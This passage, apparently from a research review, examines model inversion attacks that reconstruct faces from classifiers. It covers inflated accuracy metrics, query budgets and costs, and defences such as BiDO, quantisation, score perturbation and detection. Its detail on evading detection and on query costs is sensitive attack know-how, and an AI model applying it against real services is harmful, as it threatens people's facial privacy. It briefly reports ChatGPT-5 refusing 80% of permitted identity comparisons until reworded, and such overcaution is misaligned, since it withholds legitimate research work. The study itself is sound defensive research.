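PPA has a reported accuracy of 91.4% against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub. Out of 1,000 reconstructions, Gemini accepted about 284 and rejected 716. The evaluation classifier accepted 269 (94.7%) of the first group and 645 (90.1%) of the second, so 645 of the 914 reported successes, or 71%, are false. The corrected accuracy, based on Gemini's judgments, is 28.4%.

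The same calculation gives very different results for other attacks:

| Attack and target model | Public data | Reported accuracy | False positive rate | Accuracy by Gemini | False share of reported successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, ResNet-18 | FFHQ | 91.4% | 90.1% | 28.4% | 71% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18 | MetFaces | 72.5% | 72.2% | 1.6% | 98% |
| PLG-MI, VGG16 | CelebA | 98.7% | 99.5% | 73.7% | 26% |
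| KED-MI, VGG16 | FFHQ | 42.5% | 41.3% | 38.1% | 60% |
| BREP-MI, VGG16 | not stated | 80.9% | 79.0% | 72.9% | 26% |

PLG-MI has the highest false positive rate in the study, but only about a quarter of its successes are false, because most of its images were good likenesses. KED-MI's reported accuracy looks almost right only because two errors nearly cancel out. The evaluation classifier rejected 56% of the KED-MI images that Gemini accepted and accepted 41% of those that Gemini rejected.

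The correction can also change rankings. PLG-MI leads BREP-MI by 18 points on the usual measure, but they are level by Gemini's count. This is despite PLG-MI having access to the target model's gradients, while BREP-MI uses only its predicted labels. If the same were true of other attacks, part of the gap between white-box and black-box methods would come from the evaluation.

In general, let $p$ be the true share of good likenesses, $t$ the share of those that the evaluation classifier accepts, and $f$ the false positive rate. The reported accuracy is $A = pt + (1-p)f$, so

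$$p = \frac{A-f}{t-f}$$

For PPA this is (0.914 − 0.901) / (0.947 − 0.901), or about 28%. The denominator is only 0.046, so small changes in the inputs change the result a lot. If the false positive rate were one percentage point lower, the result would be 41%.

The denominator is small because the evaluation classifier barely separates the two groups. It accepted 94.7% of PPA's good likenesses and 90.1% of the bad ones. For PLG-MI, it accepted a slightly higher share of the bad ones than of the good ones. Either the evaluation classifier or Gemini can't tell good reconstructions from bad ones, so the interpretation of these results depends on how well Gemini judges them.

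### Checking the judge against people

On real photos from FaceScrub, Gemini classified 94% of matching pairs and 4% of non-matching pairs as matches. Reconstructions are harder to classify. Ho and colleagues had four people judge 300 of them, 30 from each of ten set-ups, and kept the 215 on which at least three people agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the images that people had accepted, but also 23% of those that people had rejected.

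Gemini's judgments are clearly better than chance, and when they differ from people's, it is usually because Gemini accepts an image that people reject. If it were wrong at those rates on the PPA images, the true accuracy would be about 8% rather than 28%. But its error rate can't be the same everywhere. In the IF-GMI test with a generator trained on paintings, it accepted only 1.6% of images, which would be impossible if it wrongly accepted 23% of bad likenesses. With paintings, it may instead reject fair likenesses because they don't look like photographs.

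The four people split two to two on each of the 85 discarded images, since an image was kept if at least three of them gave the same yes-or-no answer. These images make up more than a quarter of the reconstructions, and there may be no right answer for Gemini to give on them.

Ho and colleagues also measured the evaluation classifier's false positive rate with people as the reference, and got 43.7%. That is still high, but it is lower than the rate in 22 of the 23 undefended set-ups with Gemini as the reference. Gemini rejected only 5% of the images that people accepted, too few to explain the whole difference. The same comparison puts Gemini's false positive rate at 15%, not 23%, so the comparison presumably covers other images or counts them differently, but they don't say which. I think the finding that the usual accuracy is inflated is well supported, but the exact size of the inflation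 is uncertain.

Other choices had smaller effects. Rewording the question changed the result in one set-up by about 3 points, and switching to Gemini 2.5 changed it by less than one point. ChatGPT-5 at first refused 80% of matching pairs, but after Ho and colleagues removed the wording about identity, it answered nearly all of them, with about the same accuracy as Gemini.

Participants in earlier human studies had easier tasks. Fredrikson and colleagues asked crowd workers to pick the right person out of five photos, and An and colleagues asked participants to choose the better of two reconstructions. A reconstruction can pass either test without convincing a viewer that it shows the target.

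### The evaluation classifier can also understate leakage

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* compares two evaluation classifiers on the same images. One had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the model and so pushes it towards features that people can see. The target models were two versions of a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, and the attack was PPA:

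| Target model's training | Ordinary evaluation classifier | Adversarially trained evaluation classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Adversarial | 43.0% | 90.1% |

The first model seems to leak about twice as much as the second when measured with the ordinary evaluation classifier, but less than the second when measured with the other classifier. The paper concludes that the usual attack accuracy understates leakage from models that rely on visible features.

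Attack accuracy may also partly measure how similar the target model and the evaluation classifier are, since each classifier in the table gives its higher score to the target model trained the same way it was. Distances in FaceNet's features support this reading. The two sets of reconstructions are 0.81 and 0.85 from the real photos, a much smaller difference than either column of the table suggests. The pattern is less consistent on CelebA, where the ordinary target model scored slightly higher with the adversarially trained classifier (52% against 46%).

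### Are long query-driven searches more prone to false positives?

Li and colleagues attribute RLB-MI's distorted but highly rated faces to its large number of queries, which lets the search turn an image into a transferable adversarial example. The effect was more obvious on the models trained on VGGFace, which covers fewer people than their other datasets. They show examples of these faces but don't count how often they occur.

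Li and colleagues' distance measurements fit their explanation. In all four comparisons on models trained on VGGFace2, RLB-MI's accuracy was 14 to 18 points higher than black-box MIRROR's, but its images were further from the nearest real photo. These results don't show that the number of queries is the cause, since RLB-MI also used a simpler generator and had no equivalent of MIRROR's clipping, which Li and colleagues credit with reducing the problem.

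Other evidence suggests that false positives can be common without a long black-box search. PPA evaluates the target model about 14,000 times in its main search, compared with RLB-MI's 80,000 queries, but had a false positive rate of 90% in one of Ho and colleagues' tests. BREP-MI, which can run for a very long time, had a rate of 79% on VGG16. With CelebA as public data, the white-box attacks KED-MI and PLG-MI had rates of 70% and 99% on the same type of network.

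The late declines in RLB-MI and DarkerBB are signs of a kind of overfitting to the target model that a second network can detect. Transferable false positives would not cause such a decline, because the second network would still assign the images to the target class. Testing whether these false positives build up during a search would require saving images at intervals and showing them to people.

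The simpler kind of overfitting also occurs in shorter runs. Liu and Zhu limited RLB-MI to 10,000 episodes, a quarter of the usual number, and the evaluation classifier still rejected 18 of the 32 palmprints that the target model accepted. They also let a run stop early once the target model's confidence was at least 0.999999 and had stopped improving. Stopping early saves queries, but an adversarial example can meet this condition as easily as a good likeness can.

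Ho and colleagues did not test RLB-MI, so they give no false positive rate for correcting its published accuracies. Using another attack's rate instead doesn't work. BREP-MI's rates would lower RLB-MI's accuracy from 79.3% to 11% on Face.evoLVe, but only from 80.4% to 53% on ResNet-152.

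## Can accuracies reported in different papers be compared?

Researchers who propose a new attack usually rerun older ones for comparison, so the same attack on the same dataset can have several published scores. The table lists the scores for four attacks in the papers that introduced RLB-MI, DBB-MI and PPO-MI. The first five rows use CelebA as both private and public data, and the last four use PubFig83 as private data and FFHQ as public data.

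| Attack and target | RLB-MI paper | DBB-MI paper | PPO-MI paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLB-MI, VGG16 | 65.9% | 64.2% | 64.8% |
| RLB-MI, ResNet-152 | 80.4% | 81.2% | 78.9% |
| KED-MI, VGG16 | 70.3% | 68.4% | 68.3% |
| KED-MI, ResNet-152 | 76.5% | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| MIRROR, ResNet-152 | 57.0% | 64.0% | 41.1% |
| RLB-MI, PubFig83 | 40.0% | 36.0% | 37.9% |
| KED-MI, PubFig83 | 30.0% | 34.0% | 88.0% |
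| MIRROR, PubFig83 | 26.0% | 30.0% | 4.0% |
| GMI, PubFig83 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 28.0% |

Different papers report similar accuracies for RLB-MI. *PPO-MI* also lists 76.3% for it on CelebA, but this figure was probably measured on the Face.evoLVe network, like the mislabelled 79.7% for the PPO-MI method. It would still differ slightly from the 77.4% that the paper lists for RLB-MI on Face.evoLVe.

The 88% for KED-MI has no such explanation. That would be 44 of the 50 people in PubFig83, compared with 15 for Han and colleagues and 17 for Bao and colleagues. Shou reports using StyleGAN2 for all the attacks that need a generator, and a stronger generator might have helped KED-MI. But RLB-MI's score hardly changed, and MIRROR, which was designed for a StyleGAN, fell to 4%. Shou also describes MIRROR, a genetic algorithm, as a form of mirror descent, which is a gradient method, so it is unclear which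 method produced the 4%.

Papers report similar accuracies for BREP-MI on CelebA but not on PubFig83. Han and colleagues, Bao and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues all measured between 72% and 74% against Face.evoLVe or FaceNet64 models trained on CelebA. On PubFig83, Han's and Bao's groups both measured 40%, Nguyen's group measured 56%, and Kahla and colleagues, who designed the attack, measured 66%. With FFHQ as the public data, the PubFig83 results were 36% for Han's group, 38% for Bao's and 73% for Nguyen's.

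### How much could be chance?

On PubFig83, RLB-MI reached 42% accuracy and BREP-MI reached 40%. That is a difference of one person out of 50, which could easily be due to chance. Larger differences can also be due to chance.

If an attack recovers a share $p$ of $n$ people, and those people are like a random sample of the people it might have targeted, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

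For 42% of 50 people this is 7 points. Comparing two attacks adds the error of the second score. The last column below gives the gap that two attacks scoring near 50% would need before chance became an unlikely explanation (at the usual 95% level, treating the two scores as independent):

| People attacked | One person is worth | Standard error | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 points | 7.1 points | 20 points |
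| 200 | 0.5 points | 3.5 points | 10 points |
| 300 | 0.3 points | 2.9 points | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1 points | 1.6 points | 4 points |

By this standard, RLB-MI's 15-point lead over BREP-MI on the 200 people of FaceScrub is real, but its 7.5-point lead over KED-MI there might not be. PPO-MI's lead over RLB-MI on CelebA is 3.4 points. The paper lists 300 target identities for that dataset, which makes the lead about one standard error. (Its text also mentions using only 100 classes, which would make the lead weaker still.)

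Some papers omit the number of people attacked. Bao and colleagues do not state it for CelebA, but all 24 of the CelebA accuracies in their comparisons with other attacks are multiples of 0.2%. If the last digit were random, the chance of this would be one in 17 million, so they probably scored 500 images. In that case, the 1.7-point difference between their RLB-MI score on VGG16 and the original paper's could easily be due to chance, but the 6-point difference for KED-MI on ResNet-152 probably isn't.

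Li and colleagues confirm in their supplement that they attacked 49 people per model. Most of SMILE's scores could be averages over three runs of 49 people each, but a few, such as 37.66%, could not, so the number of people counted must have varied.

Competing attacks usually target the same people, so papers could replace these rough margins with more accurate ones by listing the people each attack recovered. On PubFig83, RLB-MI recovered 21 people and BREP-MI recovered 20. The standard error of this 2-point difference depends on how many people both attacks recovered, which can't be worked out from the totals. It is about 2 points if all 20 are among the 21, and about 13 points if the two groups have nobody in common.

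Error bars help in comparing accuracies only if the reader knows what varied. SMILE's error bars cover three runs against the same people. Shumaker and colleagues ran each configuration 30 times and computed 95% confidence intervals, which is unusually thorough, but most of their experiments used a dataset with ten categories of object. Thirty runs show how repeatable the attack is on those ten categories, but little about how well it would work on others.

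The benchmark *MIBench* describes its error bars as the variation across target labels, which here are people. It reports 84.4% ± 3.6 for PPA, from five images of each of 530 people, but the 3.6 must measure something else. With five images, each person's accuracy is a multiple of 20%, so an average of 84.4% implies a standard deviation between people of at least 8 points. The 3.6 is also too large to be the standard error of the average, which could be at most 1.6 points.

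### Conditions that change the score

Many of the larger differences in reported accuracy come from how the experiments were set up. *MIBench* is useful for studying these differences because it reruns attacks while changing one or two conditions at a time.

Attack accuracy varies with the target model. PPA scored 84.4% against IR-152, a network that classifies 98.2% of its test photos correctly, but 26.3% against a VGG16 trained on the same people, which has a test accuracy of 87.8%. The white-box attack PLG-MI dropped from 99.8% to 46.5%. The two networks also differ in architecture, but in a separate test on ResNet-152 models of varying accuracy, most attacks did better against the more accurate ones.

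Reported accuracies are hard to compare between papers that train their own targets. Han and colleagues attacked a FaceScrub model with a test accuracy of 97%, while Shou lists one with 89.1%. Bao and colleagues give no test accuracies for their targets.

Two papers can rank the same attacks differently if they use different public photos. On a high-resolution CelebA model, PLG-MI scored 95.3% and PPA 93.6% with public photos from FFHQ. With the painted faces of MetFaces, PLG-MI fell to 12.6% and PPA to 46.3%, while a third white-box attack, IF-GMI, lost only 5 points.

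The generator matters in the same way. Han and colleagues gave MIRROR and BREP-MI the same simple GAN, and the attacks reached 25% and 26% accuracy on FaceScrub with FFHQ as public data. *MIBench* gives MIRROR a StyleGAN and BREP-MI a simpler generator, and on the same pair of datasets MIRROR reaches 53% and BREP-MI 35%. Both comparisons are reasonable, but the first is closer to a test of the search method, while the second tests the whole attack as designed.

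**Resolution.** The best black-box attack in *MIBench* depends on image size:

| Attack | 64 × 64 pixels | 224 × 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| LOKT | 83.4% | 32.8% |
| MIRROR, black-box | 52.6% | 61.1% |
| BREP-MI | 35.4% | 34.2% |

The columns differ in target model and evaluation classifier as well as resolution. Even so, someone who read only one column would choose the wrong attack for the other setting.

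A researcher who shortens an older attack to save computing time when using it as a baseline could nearly halve its accuracy without changing the method. *MIBench* measured an accuracy of 84.4% for PPA when it ran the attack on 20 latent vectors for 600 steps each, but only 43.3% at 50 steps each. Raising the number of vectors to 50, still with 50 steps each, increased accuracy only to 49.6%.

**Who counts, and which image counts.** Leaving out the people for whom BREP-MI never finds a starting face gives it a higher accuracy than counting them as failures. The final image matters too. Han and colleagues kept the images that the target model scored highest, whereas *MIBench* reconstructs five images per person and averages over them. If a paper instead counted a person as recovered when any one of five images passed, an attack whose images succeed 40% of the time could report

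$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%$$

assuming the five images succeed or fail independently. An attacker could not achieve this by submitting one image, because the target model's confidence does not reveal which of the five the evaluation classifier will accept.

### What a shared benchmark fixes

*MIBench* covers 12 attacks and 7 defences in one software package. It standardises how the datasets are split and cropped, provides a common procedure for training target models, and computes the same nine measures for every attack. Zhou and colleagues say that using the same target models and public data removes much of the variation that makes published numbers incomparable.

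It does not compare the reinforcement learning attacks with the rest on equal terms. RLB-MI took 10,633 seconds per person, or nearly three hours, compared with 161 for black-box MIRROR and 298 for BREP-MI. Attacking all 530 people in FaceScrub at that rate would take about 65 days, so the main results omit RLB-MI. In a smaller test on 100 people from CelebA, RLB-MI scored 78%, within the range that Han and colleagues found across their three target models. This helps confirm the original result, but the smaller test did not include the other black-box attacks.

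Scores from a shared evaluation classifier are also consistent, but they can still be wrong. Ho and colleagues found high false positive rates for many attacks. In *MIBench*, black-box MIRROR scores higher than white-box MIRROR, but a user study gave the opposite order. In the study, 160 people saw five real photos of a person and picked the three reconstructions that looked most like that person. They picked white-box MIRROR's images 49% of the time and black-box MIRROR's 3% of the time.

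*MIBench* reports the running time of each attack in seconds. This is a sensible measure for white-box attacks, but for black-box attacks the number of queries matters more, and an attack that runs slowly on a researcher's own hardware may still need few queries.

### Counting queries

*PPO-MI* reports 40,000 queries per person for RLB-MI, while the SMILE paper reports 80,000, counting two images for each episode. With the published settings, the two images are identical, so a program that follows the algorithm literally sends each image twice. An attacker who noticed this could reuse the first answer and make only 40,000 queries.

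Counts for MIRROR differ for another reason. *PPO-MI* lists 100,000 queries, and MIRROR's designers put the genetic search at fewer than 100,000. Li and colleagues instead count 100,000 for the initial pool of faces, which serves every target, and 20,000 more for each person. An attack's total cost for $N$ people is

$$Q = F + cN$$

where $F$ is the number of queries the attacker makes once per target model and $c$ is the number for each person. The table applies this to the counts by Li and colleagues and adds a second row for RLB-MI and another for SMILE, whose paper gives two budgets for the final search.

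| Attack | Once ($F$) | Per person ($c$) | 1 person | 10 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLB-MI, every image sent | 0 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 800,000 | 4,000,000 |
| RLB-MI, no duplicates | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 400,000 | 2,000,000 |
| MIRROR, black-box | 100,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 | 300,000 | 1,100,000 |
| SMILE, 1,000-query search | 2,500 | 1,000 | 3,500 | 12,500 | 52,500 |
| SMILE, 2,500-query search | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 27,500 | 127,500 |

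MIRROR needs more queries than RLB-MI for one person but, on the count of 80,000, fewer for two. Li and colleagues report that SMILE uses about 5% as many queries as the leading black-box attacks. The least favourable combination of rows gives about 12%, so SMILE reduces the number of queries by at least a factor of eight.

LOKT is the extreme case of a method that makes its queries once for all targets. Its 12 million queries on a model of 1,000 people would be excessive for one target, but further targets need no more queries. LOKT would use fewer queries in total than RLB-MI beyond 150 people if RLB-MI needed 80,000 per person, or beyond 300 if it needed 40,000. It would therefore look less efficient than RLB-MI in a paper that reported only the queries for one person, but more efficient in one that reported only the average over a thousand.

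### What the queries would cost

At a tenth of a cent per call, RLB-MI costs 80 dollars for one person and 4,000 dollars for fifty. SMILE, with its shorter search, costs 3.50 dollars for one person and 52.50 dollars for fifty. LOKT's training would cost 12,000 dollars.

Eighty dollars would hardly deter an attacker interested in one particular person. Detection may be a bigger obstacle. Li and colleagues point out that a search for one face produces a long series of similar images, which a provider could notice and block. They did not test this on a live service.

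MIRROR also reports a test on a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure, in which no abnormal behaviour was detected. The test used about 2,000 queries, which would cost around 2 dollars at the same price. This shows that a small attack can go unnoticed, but a provider might still notice 80,000 similar faces, which is 40 times as many. Li and colleagues count 120,000 queries for MIRROR's first target, 60 times as many as in the Azure test, so the test doesn't show that the accuracies from the larger runs can be reached undetected or for 2 dollars.

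### The minimum for a fair comparison

Two attacks can be compared fairly if a paper reports at least the following:

- how many people the target model covers, how many the researchers attacked, how they chose them, and which ones each attack recovered
- the target model's architecture, image size and test accuracy
- the public photos and the generator, with at least one test in which all the attacks share both
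- the evaluation classifier and its accuracy on real photos, along with a judge that did not learn from the private data
- how many images each attack submits per person, and a rule for choosing them that uses only information an attacker would have
- the uncertainty from having attacked a limited number of people, separately from the variation between runs
- every query to the target model, including those for initial faces, surrogate training and final selection, divided into one-off and per-person costs
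- accuracy at several query budgets, fixed before the test

The last item matters most for judging search methods. Li and colleagues compare RLB-MI after 80,000 queries with SMILE after 3,500, which shows each method's accuracy at only one query count. Since RLB-MI's accuracy rises fastest early on, it may need far fewer than 80,000 queries to get most of its final accuracy. SMILE improved when Li and colleagues doubled the final search from 1,000 to 2,000 queries or trained the surrogate on more faces. Nobody has published RLB-MI's accuracy on these large models after 3,500 queries, or SMILE's after 80,000.

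Plotting both curves would show whether the reinforcement learning agent searches less effectively or was just given more queries than it needed. The comparison would have to state the number of people targeted, because SMILE's first 2,500 queries are shared across all targets, so the curves for one person and for fifty could differ. It should also include a baseline that picks the best of the same number of random faces.

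## How do defences and altered outputs affect the search?

A search without gradients depends entirely on the target model's answers. A defender can retrain the model so that its answers guide the search less well, or keep the model and alter the answers before returning them. Either change may remove information about the person, or may only make it harder to find, in which case the protection lasts until somebody designs a better search.

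### Training a model to resist inversion

MID, the defence in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization* (2020), limits how much information the prediction contains about the input image. BiDO makes the network's intermediate features depend less on the image and more on the label. The transfer-learning defence starts from a network trained on other images and trains only its later layers on the private photos, so fewer parameters can store private details.

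Negative label smoothing changes the training loss. With $C$ identities and strength $\alpha$, the loss for a photo of person $y$ is

$$-(1-\alpha)\ln p_y - \frac{\alpha}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\ln p_c$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary training. A positive $\alpha$ trains the model to leave some probability for other people. A negative $\alpha$ flips the sign of the second term, so training pushes other people's scores even closer to zero.

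All four methods require training, which *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning* (2024) describes as potentially impractical for a well-established model.

### False certainty

A model trained this way can become very sure about faces it has never seen. In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang and colleagues call this false certainty and measure it as the average top confidence score on photos of strangers. These are their results for a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub:

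| Training | Test accuracy | Average confidence on strangers | PPA attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.4% | 0.42 | 85.9% |
| BiDO | 92.5% | 0.60 | 49.4% |
| BiDO+ | 93.2% | 0.22 | 52.4% |
| MIDRE | 90.6% | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Negative label smoothing | 92.2% | 0.90 | 16.0% |
| Transfer learning | 91.7% | 0.48 | 25.9% |
| Input Mixup | 94.6% | 0.27 | 10.9% |

MIDRE erases random patches of the training photos. BiDO+ adds photos of outsiders to BiDO's training to reduce its overconfidence. Input Mixup trains on blends of two photos, with the labels blended in the same proportion.

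A model's false confidence misleads an inversion attack because the attack starts from a stranger's face. An ordinary model gives high scores only to faces close to the target person's, so a rising score means a closer likeness. Models trained with BiDO, MIDRE or negative smoothing also give high scores to faces that look quite different. The attack reaches such faces early, so the model's confidence approaches its maximum and the gradient fades while the face is still wrong.

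Zhang and colleagues trained eight versions of each of these three defences. Within each defence, the versions with higher confidence on strangers had lower attack accuracy, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.96. But false certainty can't fully explain the protection, because BiDO+ cut BiDO's confidence on strangers from 0.60 to 0.22 and kept nearly all of its protection. Mixup also gave the best protection in the table with less confidence on strangers than ordinary training.

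False certainty also makes a face recogniser worse at rejecting strangers. If the operator sets the confidence threshold so that the system accepts 95% of photos of known people, the ordinary model accepts 19% of strangers, while the model trained with negative label smoothing accepts 98%.

Zhang and colleagues tested only white-box attacks, PPA and a successor called PPDG. In their temperature experiment, making the scores sharper or softer changed PPA's accuracy, probably because PPA selects images by confidence score. The result may also be relevant to black-box searches, which use scores to select candidates throughout the search and so would have more opportunities to select poor ones.

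### Black-box attacks on defended models

Li and colleagues tested black-box attacks on defended models directly. They trained two target models on VGGFace2, one a MobileNetV2 and the other a Swin Transformer. The table identifies each by its test accuracy without a defence:

| Defence | Undefended test accuracy | Test accuracy lost | PPA | MIRROR, black-box | RLB-MI | SMILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
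| BiDO | 94.5% | 2.3 points | 93.9% | 12.2% | 8.2% | 22.5% |
| BiDO | 93.2% | 1.6 points | 55.1% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 22.5% |
| MID | 94.5% | 3.2 points | 93.9% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 14.3% |
| MID | 93.2% | 3.7 points | 83.7% | 4.1% | 18.4% | 6.1% |
| Negative smoothing | 94.5% | 2.1 points | 87.8% | 8.2% | 4.1% | 30.6% |
| Negative smoothing | 93.2% | 0.7 points | 65.3% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 24.5% |
| Transfer learning | 94.5% | 0.7 points | 81.6% | 6.1% | 14.3% | 20.4% |
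| Transfer learning | 93.2% | 1.2 points | 34.7% | 2.0% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that defences affect black-box attacks much more than white-box ones. The contrast is most striking in the first row, where PPA still scores 93.9% and RLB-MI scores 8.2%. But the table has no row for the undefended models, so it doesn't show how much accuracy each attack lost. On an undefended ResNet50 trained on the same dataset, RLB-MI scored 43% or 63%, depending on the generator, and PPA scored 98% or more. If the models in the table would be about as vulnerable without defences, RLB-MI lost most of its accuracy in the first row and PPA lost almost none. In the last row, both attacks lost much of their accuracy.

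SMILE did best among the black-box attacks in seven of the eight rows. The exception was MID on the 93.2% model, where RLB-MI recovered three times as many people as SMILE.

A defence that barely slows a gradient attack could still stop a score-based search for several reasons, though we can't tell them apart from Li and colleagues' table. One is that the search may need more queries to find a good direction. Suppose that 20% of small random changes to a face improve its score on an ordinary model, but only 2% do on a defended one. With 1,000 queries, a search like SMILE's final step would then find about 20 improvements instead of 200. A white-box attacker computes the direction with one backward pass in either case.

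White-box attackers can also get around saturated confidence scores by using the raw scores, whereas RLB-MI's reward relies on confidence.

Falsely confident outputs would also damage SMILE's surrogate. If the target model assigns nearly all its confidence to one person instead of spreading it across several, 2,500 outputs contain much less information about everyone else.

### Quantisation: less information or a harder search?

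Quantisation stores a network's weights and activations (the numbers passed between layers) with fewer bits, usually to save memory and computing time. It rounds each number to the nearest multiple of some step. If the step is 0.1, then 0.34 and 0.341 both become 0.3. A tiny change in the input usually doesn't change the rounded output, so the slope of the rounding function is zero almost everywhere.

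When Liu and Zhu ran the white-box attack PLG-MI on 8-bit palmprint models, the gradient was zero for one architecture and unavailable for another, although the models still answered queries normally. The missing gradient only hinders optimisation, since an attacker with the parameters could build an ordinary floating-point copy or replace the zero gradients with approximate ones, which Liu and Zhu use to fine-tune their quantised models.

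Black-box attacks never needed the gradient, so any protection against them must come from changed answers. The palmprint results for RLB-MI and BREP-MI, measured by strict success (the target model and the evaluation classifier must both agree), were:

| Version of the palmprint model | Test accuracy | RLB-MI | BREP-MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 99.01% | 54% | 20% |
| 8-bit | 98.03% | 40% | 30% |
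| 6-bit | 98.03% | 28% | 18% |
| 4-bit | 60.10% | 32% | 20% |
| 4-bit, fine-tuned | 96.55% | 26% | 12% |

The last row shows Liu and Zhu's own defence. It adjusts the rounding to recover accuracy, and penalises the model if the identities move further apart than they were in the initial 4-bit version. The defence reduced RLB-MI's successes from 27 of the 50 people to 13, and lowered test accuracy by about 2.5 points. The reported accuracy may be slightly too high, because Liu and Zhu used the test photos to choose which version of the model to keep.

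Most of the reduction seems to come from quantisation and ordinary fine-tuning. In one experiment, RLB-MI scored 28% without the special penalties and 24% with them at the same test accuracy, a difference of two people.

**What the attacker could know.** Liu and Zhu separate the information available to an attacker from the attacker's ability to use it. Let $X$ be a private image, $O$ everything the attacker observes, including all answers to queries, and $\hat X$ the reconstruction. Then

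$$I(X;\hat X) \le I(X;O)$$

No reconstruction can contain more information about the image than the attacker collected, and a poor search may use only a little of that information. This limit applies to recovering a particular image, not to producing a likeness of the person.

They also estimated how much the predicted class reveals about a palmprint image. At full precision, the estimate was 3.77 nats, close to the maximum of 3.91 for 50 people. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) It changed little at 8 and 6 bits and fell to 2.66 when both weights and activations had 4 bits. But RLB-MI's success rate had already dropped from 54% to 28% at 6 bits. This suggests that quantisation made the search harder before it removed much information, although the estimate covers single predictions, not a series of queries.

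Where the search is merely harder, runs longer than the shortened ones Liu and Zhu gave RLB-MI might recover some of the loss.

The protection did not carry over well to other data. On iris images, the fine-tuned 4-bit model lowered RLB-MI's success only from 90.7% to 86.7%. On faces, one 3.5-bit model with positive label smoothing raised RLB-MI's success from 57.9% to 60.4%, while the label-only attacks BREP-MI and LOKT became less successful. Liu and Zhu suggest that smoothing lowers the highest scores, but that RLB-MI can still use their relative sizes.

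### Rounding, hiding and perturbing the scores

A provider can also round the scores it returns. With two decimal places, every score below 0.005 becomes 0.00. The average score in a 1,000-person model is 0.001, so most random faces would score 0.00 for the target. Rounding would make RLB-MI much less effective, because it uses logarithms to magnify differences between tiny scores.

False certainty and rounding together remove more information from a model's outputs than either does alone. When the ordinary FaceScrub model of Zhang and colleagues is given a stranger's photo, it assigns an average probability of 0.0011 to each of the 529 people who are not the top match. With negative label smoothing, the average falls to 0.0002. Rounded to three decimals, these averages become 0.001 and 0.000.

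If a defence hides all the scores, the attacker sees only the label. This stops RLB-MI in its published form, but BREP-MI and LOKT were designed for label-only attacks.

Random noise mainly raises the number of queries an attacker needs. If two faces differ by 0.001 in their true scores and the provider adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, an attacker would have to query each face about 200 times and average the scores to reduce the noise in the difference to 0.001. Repeating a query doesn't help if the service always returns the same altered answer to the same image. Noise also makes the scores less useful to honest users.

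*Stealthy Shield Defense* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more selective change. Its defence, SSD, alters the scores after the model has computed them and needs no retraining. Its stated aim is to minimise conditional mutual information, which is the information the output carries about the input image beyond its class.

According to Liu and Zhu, SSD can change the scores by at most $\varepsilon H(p)$ in total, where $H$ is the entropy of the scores and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and three people, scores of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, so the limit is 0.011. Scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 have an entropy of 1.08, so the limit is 0.108. Moving slightly more than 0.025 from the first person to the second would then change the label, for a total change of just over 0.05, about half the limit. SSD therefore preserves the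 labels of clear photos but may change those of the uncertain faces that a search passes through.

In Liu and Zhu's tests on a full-precision iris model, SSD had little effect. RLB-MI's strict success fell from 90.7% to 82.7% and BREP-MI's from 66.0% to 65.3%. On a 4.5-bit model with positive label smoothing, which gives less decisive scores, BREP-MI's success fell from 63.3% to 37.3%, but test accuracy also dropped from 92.8% to 87.6%. SSD reduced BREP-MI's success on all seven models tested. Its effect on RLB-MI was less predictable, and on one 4-bit model it raised success from 81.3% to 88.0%.

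### Differential privacy and gradient pruning

Bao and colleagues did not test DBB-MI against differential privacy or gradient pruning in their preprint, and the abstract of the 2025 journal version mentions no such test, so there are no results to support a claim that it withstands either defence.

Differentially private training limits the influence of each photo and adds noise to the updates. In its simplest form, adding or removing one photo changes the probability of any resulting model by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. (This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the one in SSD.) But DBB-MI is designed to reconstruct a person's likeness, and the private part of CelebA has about 30 photos of each person. For 30 photos together, the limit is $e^{30\varepsilon}$, or about ten trillion when $\varepsilon = 1$, which is practically no guarantee. The noise might still make the attack harder.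 A defender could also apply the guarantee to whole people instead of photos, but this would probably reduce accuracy more.

Gradient pruning deletes the smaller entries of a gradient, typically before participants in shared training send it to one another. It protects against someone who intercepts those gradients. The attacker in DBB-MI sees only the finished model's scores, so pruning could affect the attack only by changing the model training produces.

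### Query limits and detection

A query limit slows some attacks far more than others. At 1,000 queries a day, RLB-MI's 80,000 queries would take 80 days, or 40 without the duplicates. SMILE's 3,500 would take less than four days, and LOKT's 12 million would take about 33 years. An attacker with many accounts could go faster, so a limit per account works only if opening many accounts is difficult.

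Li and colleagues expect a detector of similar images to work, but they did not test one. It would probably find some attacks much more easily than others. RLB-MI in its published form sends pairs of identical images, and gradient estimators send pairs that differ only slightly. SMILE's first 2,500 queries are unrelated random faces, and only its final search stays close to one face. The diffusion attack of Liu and Wang labels public photos, which could look like ordinary use. An honest customer who logs in by face every day also sends a long series of similar images, so a detector that relied on similarity alone would raise false alarms.

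### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests used attacks designed for undefended models. Liu and Zhu describe their SSD attacks as non-adaptive, and Li and colleagues leave defence-insensitive black-box attacks to future work. For white-box attacks, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* runs PPA with two substitute loss functions and a learning rate ten times higher, on targets that include nine published defences, Mixup and adversarial training. An attacker facing a defence that shrinks the gradient would naturally try larger steps. Zhang and colleagues also found smaller gradients under Mixup, so the 10.9% in their table may not hold against an adaptive attacker.

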